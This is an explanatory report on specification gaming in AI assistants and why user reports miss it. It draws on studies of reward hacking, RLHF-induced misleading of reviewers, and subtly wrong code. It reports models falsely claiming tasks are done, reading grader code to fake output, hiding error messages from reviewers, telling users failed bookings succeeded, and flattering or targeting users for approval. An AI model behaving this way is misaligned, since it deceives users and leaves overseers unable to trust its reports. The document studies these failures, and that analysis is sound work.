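# Specification gaming that users cannot see, and what user reports miss

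## Specification gaming and how failures reach developers

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks for users. Some of their work looks right but is wrong, and the user may stay satisfied with it for weeks. The company that built the assistant relies partly on users to learn what goes wrong, but a user who is satisfied with the work won't report a problem.

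Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, gives an ordinary example. Greenblatt had an AI set up some new development machines with an existing script. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the AI left them out and reported that the task was done. Greenblatt had no reason to complain until he began using the machines and found that it wasn't. When he asked, the AI acknowledged that the script had failed.

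### Specification gaming and proxy reward

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the measure by which people judge a system but misses what they wanted the measure to capture. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples, many from simulated robots and games. In one, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, people watched a simulated robot hand through a camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. A false "task done" resembles the robot hand example more closely, because the hand also succeeded by giving people a false impression.

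The score that a training process uses is called a proxy reward, and it stands in for the true reward, the quality that the designers care about. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the relation between the two a formal definition. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. Invented numbers show how approval fails this condition. Suppose an assistant answers correctly 90% of the time and raters approve 80% of its answers. A retrained version answers correctly 85% of the time, in a more assured tone, and raters approve 88%. The proxy has gone up by eight points and the true reward has gone down by five. (Many authors use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" interchangeably; some keep "reward hacking" for what happens during training.)

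Assistants learn from proxies of this kind. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages of training. Developers start from a base model, a network that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it to imitate good responses written by people or other models. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Some signals come from human ratings, often through a reward model, a second network that learns to predict what people will approve. Others are automatic, such as a suite of tests that a program must pass or a known answer to a mathematics problem. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of its GPT-4o model. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts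 and impulses. Trials with a small number of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the trials, then began withdrawing it three days later. The company initially judged that the new signal had contributed to the problem, along with several other changes.

### Why wrong code, invented citations and false completion claims all count

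These failures look different, but in each one the model gets the part that a rater or checking program inspects right and the part that matters wrong. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) describes this pattern in tasks with a rigid format. When a user asks for exactly three DOIs, the permanent identifiers of scholarly articles, the model returns a neat list of three invalid ones. When a user asks for a block of code, the model returns a properly fenced block containing a patch that does not fix the bug.

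Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built opportunities for specification gaming into eight test settings. One gives the model a folder of small tasks, including one to summarize an article whose file is empty. The prompt mentions that the grading program checks only that every task has an answer in the right basic format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the file empty, read the grading code and made up a summary of the missing article. In a programming setting, one test expects an incorrect output, so correct code cannot pass every test. The model may decline to submit anything, and it has gamed the task if it submits code that passes them all.

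A model can game a specification by falsely claiming to have finished a task, even when no program grades the work. The measure is then the reader's impression of the final message, and a confident message makes a good impression whether or not the model did the work.

### Gaming or plain error

Much of this may be incompetence. A model with a poor grasp of a programming library will call functions that do not exist, however it was rewarded in training. Greenblatt says he cannot tell how far many of his own examples reflect misaligned behavior and how far they reflect a lack of ability.

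Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define specification gaming as an action that the developers or users did not intend and that the evaluation function scores highly. The definition does not depend on motive or training history, so an honest mistake counts if it passes the check but not if the check catches it. A count of gaming is therefore not a count of failures that training caused.

To investigate the cause, the same researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, each a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The trained model gamed more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average rise was 43% in settings without coding and 301% in settings with it. Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since the earlier models often got stuck in the more complicated settings and never reached the point where gaming was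 possible. Greenblatt guesses that the cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks, which he thinks has produced "apparent-success-seeking", a general tendency to make work look successful even at the expense of other goals.

Developers can occasionally trace a habit to a single reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a series of models, beginning with GPT-5.1, that kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Investigators compared training outputs with and without the creature words and found that a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. They could search for specific words, which investigators of wrong answers usually cannot do.

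### How a developer learns of a failure

After release, news of a failure can reach the developer by several routes, and they ask very different things of the user.

| Channel | What it needs from the user |
|---|---|
| Ratings (thumbs up or down) | A judgment of the answer, usually made on the spot, and a click |
| Complaints in the chat | Noticing the failure while the conversation is still open, and writing about it |
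| Support tickets | Noticing it, blaming the product, and leaving the task to describe the problem |
| Public posts | Noticing it and caring enough to tell strangers |
| Reading of logs | No complaint, but settings that let the developer use the conversation |
| Outside audits | Nothing if auditors write their own tests; shared conversations if they study real use |

User reports are deliberate signals that something went wrong, such as ratings, complaints, tickets and posts. They work, but slowly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how users began reporting worse answers from Claude in early August 2025. At first the company could not distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback. By late August the reports were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic investigated and found three infrastructure bugs.

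Much the same happened the next spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March 2026, again had trouble separating them from ordinary variation, and at first could not reproduce the problems through its own use or its evaluations. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints in *Fortune* on April 14, nine days before the company published its explanation. One cause was an instruction to make the model less wordy, which, combined with other prompt changes, made its code worse.

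Those users had noticed something, and they could compare Claude with how it had behaved a month earlier. When a fault has been present since release, users have no earlier behavior without the fault to compare against.

Two odd habits appeared with GPT-5.1, and only one was easy for users to notice. That one was mentioning goblins. After users complained that the model had become overfamiliar, OpenAI began checking its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them. The other habit was "calculator hacking", which *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes as a form of reward hacking. The model used its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. A user who receives a plausible answer has little reason to suspect that no search took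 place, but the behavior is visible in the logs. For the later GPT-5.4, OpenAI's automated graders found calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 assistant turns.

Logs also have gaps. Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file. Much professional work falls into those categories. Outside auditors usually have less data. One public source is WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they typed.

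### Hidden failures and unreported failures

A hidden failure is one that the user does not perceive in ordinary use. An unreported failure is one that led to no complaint, whether or not the user noticed it. For example, if a user sees that a function is wrong, corrects it by hand and carries on, the failure is unreported but not hidden. The number of reports depends on how likely users are to notice a failure and how likely they are to report it once they have noticed. A more prominent feedback button might lead users to report more of the failures they notice, but it does not help a user who believes a wrong answer to recognize the failure.

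Conversation logs often don't show whether a user missed a failure or noticed it and said nothing. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call a failure invisible when the user gave no overt indication of a problem. This includes their "confidence trap", in which the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, and their "walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation. A user who walks away may have been fooled, or may have seen that the answer was useless and left. "Invisible" in this sense therefore means unreported within the conversation, and it is unknown how many of these failures users didn't notice.

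Whether a failure stays hidden also depends on the user's skill with AI. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, sorted about 21,000 WildChat conversations by the user's apparent skill. Among the least fluent users, 85.6% of failures were invisible, against 22.1% among the most fluent. The most fluent users ran into more failures overall (64% of their conversations contained one, against 24%), but they also brought harder tasks. Some of the gap in visibility follows from how the conversations were labeled, because questioning and refining the assistant's output both raises a user's fluency grade and makes a failure visible. The study did not measure knowledge of the subject, which presumably matters at least as much for spotting a wrong legal citation or dosage.

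Time spent checking matters even for experts. Greenblatt once had a model merge several competing solutions to a problem and describe how they differed. One solution got its high score by cheating. A close reader could have worked this out from the description, but the model didn't flag it, and Greenblatt spent time having the model combine and tune the solutions before he found out.

Some failures also appear long after the conversation ends, unlike a broken machine, which fails at first use. A bug that only rare inputs trigger may take months to appear, and a false reference may go unnoticed until somebody else tries to look it up. By then, the person harmed may not be the person who asked the question, or may not know that an AI was involved.

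### LLM judges

Human staff cannot read logs on this scale, so developers and researchers use an LLM judge, a large language model that labels failures in conversations or outputs. Usually, a person writes instructions describing one kind of failure, and the judge reads a transcript and returns a label. OpenAI's graders worked this way, each checking the last assistant turn for a single category of misbehavior.

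What the judge can find depends on how a category is worded. OpenAI's "Fabricated Facts" category covers information that the model presents as true although its written reasoning indicates otherwise. If a model invents a reference and its reasoning shows no sign of doubt, the reference falls outside the category.

Potts and Sudhof used a more elaborate procedure in which three models first tagged every transcript with signals such as user frustration, and a judge then assigned failure labels from a short report of those tags, without seeing the conversation. On a sample of 10,000 transcripts, two different judges agreed on 94% of failure labels under this procedure, compared with 86% when they read the transcripts directly. The higher agreement does not show that the labels were more accurate, because both judges worked from the same tags and could agree on a wrong label if all three taggers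 overlooked a mistake. The judges were also far more capable than the models they were judging, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a developer monitoring its newest system would not have that advantage. Greenblatt, who has current models review one another's work, found that a misleading write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer, occasionally even when the reviewer's instructions named the exact type of cheating to look for.

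## Why training on approval favors errors people miss

The people and models that review an assistant's work also supply many of the rewards it learns from. If they approve some wrong answers, training can raise approval either by making more answers correct or by making the wrong ones harder to recognize.

### The arithmetic of approval

The share of answers that reviewers approve depends on how often the assistant is right and on how reviewers treat right and wrong answers:

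Approval = P(correct) × P(approve if correct) + P(wrong) × P(approve if wrong)

Suppose an assistant answers 60% of questions correctly, and reviewers approve 95% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Total approval is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 73%. Now suppose training makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that reviewers approve 60% of them. Approval rises to 81%, although the assistant is no more accurate. Accuracy would have to rise from 60% to about 75% to produce the same gain on its own.

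| Per 100 answers | At the start | Wrong answers more convincing | More answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 60 | about 75 |
| Approved | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| Rejected | 27 | 19 | 19 |
| Wrong but approved | 16 | 24 | about 10 |

A developer who sees only approvals and rejections cannot tell the last two columns apart. Complaints fall by the same amount in both, but in one of them 50% more wrong answers get past the reviewers.

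The incentive to make wrong answers convincing also grows as tasks get harder. At the start, raising accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.55 points of approval (the gap between 95% and 40%), while raising the approval rate for wrong answers by one point adds 0.40 (the share of answers that are wrong). If the assistant gets only 30% of answers right, the second gain rises to 0.70 and exceeds the first. The formula does not show how easily training can achieve either improvement, but a model that has stopped getting more accurate may still be able to become more convincing.

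### Testing the incentive on human reviewers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two small open models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and had people judge the models' outputs from before and after the training.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a reading-comprehension question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the training used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on such arguments. Another used a more general reward model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models and pick the better one.

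The other task used programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, but it needed to pass only the two easiest to earn the training reward. The researchers chose this reward to imitate a quick human check, because reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers drew 250 questions for each task and paid more for correct judgments. Reviewers did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice.

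| Setting | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs that reviewers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column corresponds to P(approve if wrong) in the formula and covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

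Carelessness does not seem to explain why reviewers made more errors after the training. Programming reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. A few gullible reviewers do not explain the increase either, since 71% to 90% of reviewers, depending on the setting, made more errors.

The trained model's incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Reviewers found them hard to read and relied on tests instead. One such program passed all four tests that a reviewer wrote for it but only 26.8% of the full set. On the reading questions, the model made up evidence both before and after training. The evidence it made up before training was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and reviewers found what it made up afterward more convincing.

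Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on correctness, using the known answers and the full sets of tests. People then judged the results on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. The researchers concluded that the imperfect rewards had taught the models to exploit reviewers' weaknesses.

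### What later work found

The experiment is now weaker evidence than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found major bugs. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to game, and may account for much of the result. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no support for the original claims.

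The comparison run does not resolve this criticism, because a faulty, easily gamed reward would also perform worse than an accurate one. The outputs did mislead reviewers, but it is unclear whether properly implemented RLHF would have produced them, so the percentages are a poor measure of how much commercial training increases hidden failures.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) is a mathematical analysis of models that agree with a user's false belief. It helps predict when the effect should appear. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr), where r is the response's reward and β measures how hard training pushes toward higher reward. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

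Suppose a model agrees with a false premise 20% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement as 1 and correction as 0. With β = 1, the rate of agreement rises to 40%, and with β = 2 it rises to 65%. If the model had agreed only 0.1% of the time, β = 1 would have raised the rate to less than 0.3%. This kind of training therefore has little effect on behavior the model almost never produces.

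When training pressure is light, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger pressure, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can make agreement more common even if its average reward is lower. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps between agreeing and correcting responses were common and predicted which way the model's behavior moved. The experiments concern sycophancy, but the mathematics applies to any behavior that a response either shows or does not show, such as making a convincing false claim.

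### When reviewers see only part of the work

Reviewers can also miss an error because they cannot see the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs graphics software while a reviewer reads the log. The agent can add a short instruction that hides error messages. If the log contains nothing about the installation, the reviewer has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

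As a made-up example, suppose a reviewer gives a skipped installation 0 points, a visible failure −5 and a failure that the agent hid −6. If the reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that an empty log conceals a failure, they score the empty log −3. That is better than the −5 for a visible failure, so training favors hiding failures unless the reviewer thinks the chance of concealment is above five in six.

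The general result rests on comparing how good the agent's work is with how good it looks. Let J be the average true value of the work, and J_obs the average value that reviewers infer from what they see. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate the work, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then:

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Training on the reviewers' feedback maximizes J_obs. Suppose it produces behavior that looks better than the best possible behavior but is actually worse. J_obs is then higher than for the best behavior and J is lower, so E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when reviewers overestimate the work by more, and overjustification when reviewers underestimate it by less because the agent spends effort on making a good impression at the expense of the work. In overjustification, for example, an agent might produce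 a long, unwanted log because a suspicious reviewer would otherwise assume that it had skipped a step. Both can happen together, and neither requires intent to deceive.

The theorem assumes that feedback is unlimited, that the same events always look the same to the reviewer, and that reviewers tend to prefer whatever they believe is better, given what they can see. The problem would disappear if reviewers knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly about what they could not see, but real reviewers do not.

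A training method that accounts for the reviewer's limited view can help. One such method found the best behavior in three of four small test cases where ordinary training failed. In the fourth, the feedback contained too little information to identify what the reviewer wanted.

### Ratings from users as a reward

Like these reviewers, users often read the assistant's message without seeing the work behind it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training on users' ratings. The study used language models to simulate the users and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

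In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. The assistant had already received safety training and almost always behaved acceptably before it was trained on these ratings. Afterward, it often told users that the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk them out of the trip or asked for more details as though the error had not happened.

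In another setting the assistant acted as a therapist, and only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful behavior, while it still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who read a small random sample of conversations would probably have missed the problem too.

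Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The filter in effect served as another reviewer, and training favored the behavior it missed. Mixing in safety examples did not help much either, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

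These experiments show that rewards of this kind can produce false reports of success, but not how often this happens in commercial products. The users were simulated, and the models were small by current standards. Real users who leave ratings are also not a random sample of all users. But users are in one respect easier to target than paid raters, because a conversation can reveal a good deal about the user, while a model usually has no information about the rater who will score its answer.

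The sycophantic GPT-4o update involved training on user ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. For example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a frank one, and the user-rating signal scores it 0.3 higher. The flattering answer then gets the higher combined score whenever the user-rating signal has more than 40% of the total weight.

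OpenAI's pre-release trials with users relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so an answer that pleased people would do well in the trials for the same reason it did well in training. None of the company's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, and it had not yet made its ongoing research on related problems part of the release process. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

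OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update on a Friday, and by Sunday its monitoring, which included user feedback, showed that something was wrong. Users can see flattery by reading the answer. Ratings might have encouraged false statements in the same way, but users would have had more trouble noticing them.

### Apparent-success-seeking and its rivals

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research applies this reasoning to long tasks that an assistant carries out by itself. He attributes apparent-success-seeking to poor grading of work that is hard to check. He suspects the models combine habits that scored well in training with a tendency to find justifications for them. He does not think they are pursuing a coherent hidden goal or committing deliberate sabotage.

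His evidence comes mostly from working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks, Opus 4.5 often skipped parts that were difficult and hard to check, then said it had finished. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it had not. In another case, an AI built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but they gave away the result of an intermediate step. It showed him a neatly formatted sample without comment, then identified the flaw immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

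These are one person's observations of unusually difficult work, much of it done by agents that ran unsupervised for a long time. Greenblatt expects such problems to be much less common when a user works closely with an AI on ordinary programming. What he saw also has at least three other possible explanations.

The first is limited ability. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that cannot assess it accurately. The commenter added that recognizing one's own limits is itself an ability that current models largely lack.

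Models may also learn to say "all done" out of habit from easy tasks. If a model completes nearly every task in its training, those words nearly always accompany finished work. It may then keep using them when it fails a harder task, even if no grader ever rewarded a false claim. Greenblatt allows in a footnote that poor generalization may be part of the cause.

Models may also learn a confident tone by imitating human writing, before any reinforcement learning begins. Published reports and project summaries are confident in tone and describe successes more often than abandoned attempts.

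| Explanation | What it predicts | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent-success-seeking | More false claims when the reader cannot check the work | Change what the model is told about who will inspect the work |
| Limited ability | Mistaken self-assessments in both directions | Ask for a new assessment of both finished and unfinished work |
| Habit from easy tasks | False claims on hard tasks, whether or not anyone can check | Add hard tasks with accurate reports of failure to the training |
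| Imitation of human text | False claims before reinforcement learning begins | Compare versions of the model from before and after it |

In the cases Greenblatt describes, the model quickly admitted the failure when he asked, which is evidence against limited ability as the explanation in those cases. However, his question may have suggested that something was wrong. When he once asked a model to look for issues in work that had none, it repeatedly asked him which issue he was hinting at. A fair test would ask a model the same question about work it had actually finished and count how often it wrongly confesses. Greenblatt also reports that models almost never express doubt about the quality of their own work. If they were simply bad at judging it, they should sometimes underrate it. This one-sidedness fits habit and imitation equally well.

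The experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some support to the imitation explanation. Their reading model already made up evidence when it had learned only from examples, so reinforcement learning cannot have been the original source of that behavior. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models gamed tasks more often after reinforcement learning than before it. The booking assistant is clearer evidence that rewards can create false claims, since a model that had behaved acceptably began to make them after training on ratings. These results are compatible if models first learn to invent things by imitation and rewards then determine how often and how convincingly they do so.

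A benchmark like OverclaimBench can be used to count false claims, but the count does not reveal their cause. The most direct test would be to train several copies of one model on the same tasks and vary only the grading. Graders of one copy would see only the final message, while graders of another would see the full record and penalize any failure the message left out. If the first copy made many more false claims on new tasks, the grading would be responsible. If both made them equally often, habit, imitation or limited ability would be a more likely cause. Developers could run this experiment, but outsiders rarely have access to the training of the largest models.

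How quickly the problem goes away depends on its cause. Errors caused by limited ability should become less common as models improve, but poor grading could make more capable models better at looking successful. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely eliminated. He expected versions that were easy to notice and measure to improve first, and was skeptical that commercial pressure alone would fix the rest. Customers can only press a company to fix failures they know about.

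## Code that runs but is subtly wrong

Most people check a program by running it. They notice at once if it crashes or prints nonsense, but a sensible answer shows only that it works on the input they tried. A test suite covers more inputs, though each test still just runs the code on one chosen input and compares the result with the one the tester expected.

If a function gives wrong results for 1% of the inputs it receives in use, twenty tests on randomly chosen inputs would all pass with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 tests. Real tests are also rarely a random sample. People write them for the situations they have in mind, so the tests miss cases nobody thought of, such as a blank field.

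### Forms of the fault

Programs can catch an error and carry on. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) gives an example of a function that tries to save data, catches the error if saving fails, and returns the status "ok" anyway. The rest of the program then continues as though the data had been saved. Other code of this kind returns a zero, an empty list or an old exchange rate.

Parris wrote a scanner for such patterns and ran it on 955 files from AI agents and 955 human-written files of similar size in the same languages. It flagged 0.435 serious patterns per AI file and 0.242 per human file. The biggest gap was in error handling. Results were about the same for both groups on several other checks, and human code did worse on one. A flagged pattern is not always a bug, because some programs should carry on after a minor error. Parris suspects that training penalizes a crash more heavily than a wrong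 answer, but comparing finished files cannot test that.

Code can also work on the examples its author has seen and little else. In the extreme case, a function looks up the expected answer to each test. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ordinary case, in which a developer used ChatGPT to write code that extracted information from receipts. Whenever a receipt had a new layout, the model patched the code's text pattern to accept that layout. It never wrote a general receipt parser, and the later patches caused new errors.

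A third form is the unhandled condition, where the code assumes, for example, that a list is never empty or that a customer pays only once. Tufano and colleagues counted 44 such cases in their material. Some stop the program with an error message, which at least shows the user where to look, while others produce a wrong result.

Security flaws often have no symptom in normal use, so a user could run the code for years without noticing a problem. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) gives the example of a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made one write files outside its folder.

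Finally, code can be technically valid but break a business rule. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 20 scenarios in Odoo, a system that companies use to manage sales, stock and staff. A separate program compared the final state of the database with the correct outcome. Claude reliably scored above 80% on the ten easy scenarios, but performance broke down as the researchers added constraints.

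In a small case study by Ivanov and colleagues, an agent used Odoo, a business management system, and one task required it to order only from American vendors. Odoo stores each vendor's country, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name. Odoo rejects badly formed requests, so the agent got clear feedback on errors in its code, but it got almost none when it broke company rules. It nearly always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues call this specification gaming, where the proxy is code that runs and the goal is a correct business outcome. They do not give an exact rate for the false reports of success.

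### A monthly revenue function

Suppose an employee at an online shop asks an assistant for a function that adds up a month's orders in dollars. The assistant writes this:

```python
def monthly_revenue(orders, rates):
    total = 0
    for order in orders:
        if order["currency"] is None:
            continue
        total += order["amount"] * rates[order["currency"]]
    return total
```

In Python, "continue" skips to the next order, so an order without a currency adds nothing to the total. The employee tries the function on last month's orders, all of which have a currency, and gets the correct total of $500,000.

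Two months later, the shop adds a mobile checkout that leaves the currency blank. Its orders make up 4% of revenue. True revenue rises 3% that month to $515,000, but the function returns $494,400, a fall of about 1%.

| Who could notice | Check | When | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee | Runs the function on existing orders | The same day | The total is correct |
| A colleague | Reviews the code | Within days | Skipping blank rows looks like a sensible precaution |
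| Operations staff | Watch for crashes and delays | All the time | Nothing unusual happens |
| The sales manager | Compares the total with earlier months | Two months later | Revenue seems to have dipped slightly |
| The accountant | Compares the total with payments received | At the end of the month or quarter | $20,600 is missing from the report |

The accountant complains to the team that runs the sales report, which finds that the new checkout leaves the currency blank and fixes the checkout. The totals are right again, so nobody needs to look at the function. If someone does, the version history shows which employee added it, but that employee may not remember which lines came from an assistant. It also isn't obvious that the assistant made the mistake, because every order had a currency when it wrote the code.

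A safer function would have stopped with an error at the first blank currency, or returned the number of skipped orders along with the total. The error would have been a nuisance on the day the checkout launched, but it would have made the cause easy to find.

Some developers do blame the assistant in writing. Tufano and colleagues searched public activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, from January 2022 to October 2025 for descriptions of code changes in which developers blamed a bug on one of 17 AI tools. The search returned 914 matches, and the researchers read them and found 230 to be genuine. That is very few for almost four years of public code. The search required particular wording and must have missed many cases, but it is also likely that few developers record where a bug came from.

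The researchers added problems from shared ChatGPT conversations and from interviews with 20 practitioners and researchers. In the combined collection, about a quarter of the problems were errors that typically stop code from building or running, such as calls to nonexistent functions, and about 39% were errors in what the code did. The collection includes only faults that somebody noticed and connected with an AI tool, so these figures probably understate the share of silent faults.

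### Patches that passed their tests

Researchers can look for silent faults directly by rechecking code that has passed its tests. Much of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from open-source Python projects. An AI tool writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the issue counts as solved if the patch passes a selection of the project's tests.

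*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) rechecked 877 patches that three tools had produced and SWE-bench had counted as solutions. The benchmark runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran each project's full set of tests, 7.8% of the patches failed.

They then used differential testing, which searches for inputs on which two versions of a program behave differently. A language model tried to write tests that would pass with the AI's patch and fail with the developers' own fix, or the reverse. It succeeded for 29.6% of the patches.

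A difference in behavior is not necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue did not specify what the software should do in the disputed case. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed every test the developers had written.

From these figures, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all the patches counted as solved were wrong. The estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Neither figure includes wrong patches for which the language model failed to find a revealing test.

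One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected ordinary points. The AI's patch switched the check off in that mode. Ordinary points then worked, as the person who reported the bug had wanted, but so did points with imaginary coordinates. The developers repaired the check instead.

Project maintainers can also recheck patches. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that the maintainers would still have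 rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

The figure covers several kinds of problems that a passing test can miss, so it does not mean that half the patches were wrong. Some failed to fix the issue or broke other code, but others only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The AI tools also had a single attempt, whereas human contributors can usually revise their work after a review.

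Tests may also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution can fail them even if it is valid. METR checked a small sample of patches that had failed the tests and found a valid patch for only one of 27 issues, which suggests that wrongly accepted patches are the larger problem on this benchmark. Both studies used tools and models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better.

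### Security flaws and users' confidence

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which 47 people attempted security-related programming tasks. Those who could use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model wrote less secure code than the others and were more likely to think their code was secure.

Later experiments have not reproduced the first result. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers build part of a small web application with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. The working solutions had average security scores of 1.81, 2.07 and 2.26 out of 5, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Gemini seemed to help with some well-known problems. About 40% of the programs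 written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with at most 20% of those written with Gemini. But at least 93% of the programs in every group had a flaw that could let another website send requests in the user's name.

*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) studied 44 professional developers, who each did one task with GitHub Copilot and another without it. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to let an application read a Google account. On the harder task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. None of the code the researchers assessed was fully secure on either task. For example, none of the connection code checked that the certificate matched the server's name. The connection works without that check,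 but an attacker may be able to impersonate the server.

The developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Even so, only four of the 44 disagreed with the statement that they had solved the first task securely, and only seven disagreed on the second. Copilot had no significant effect on these answers, so it may not have caused the overconfidence. But on the harder task, it doubled the number of insecure programs that worked. Those matter more than insecure programs that don't work, which are unlikely to reach customers.

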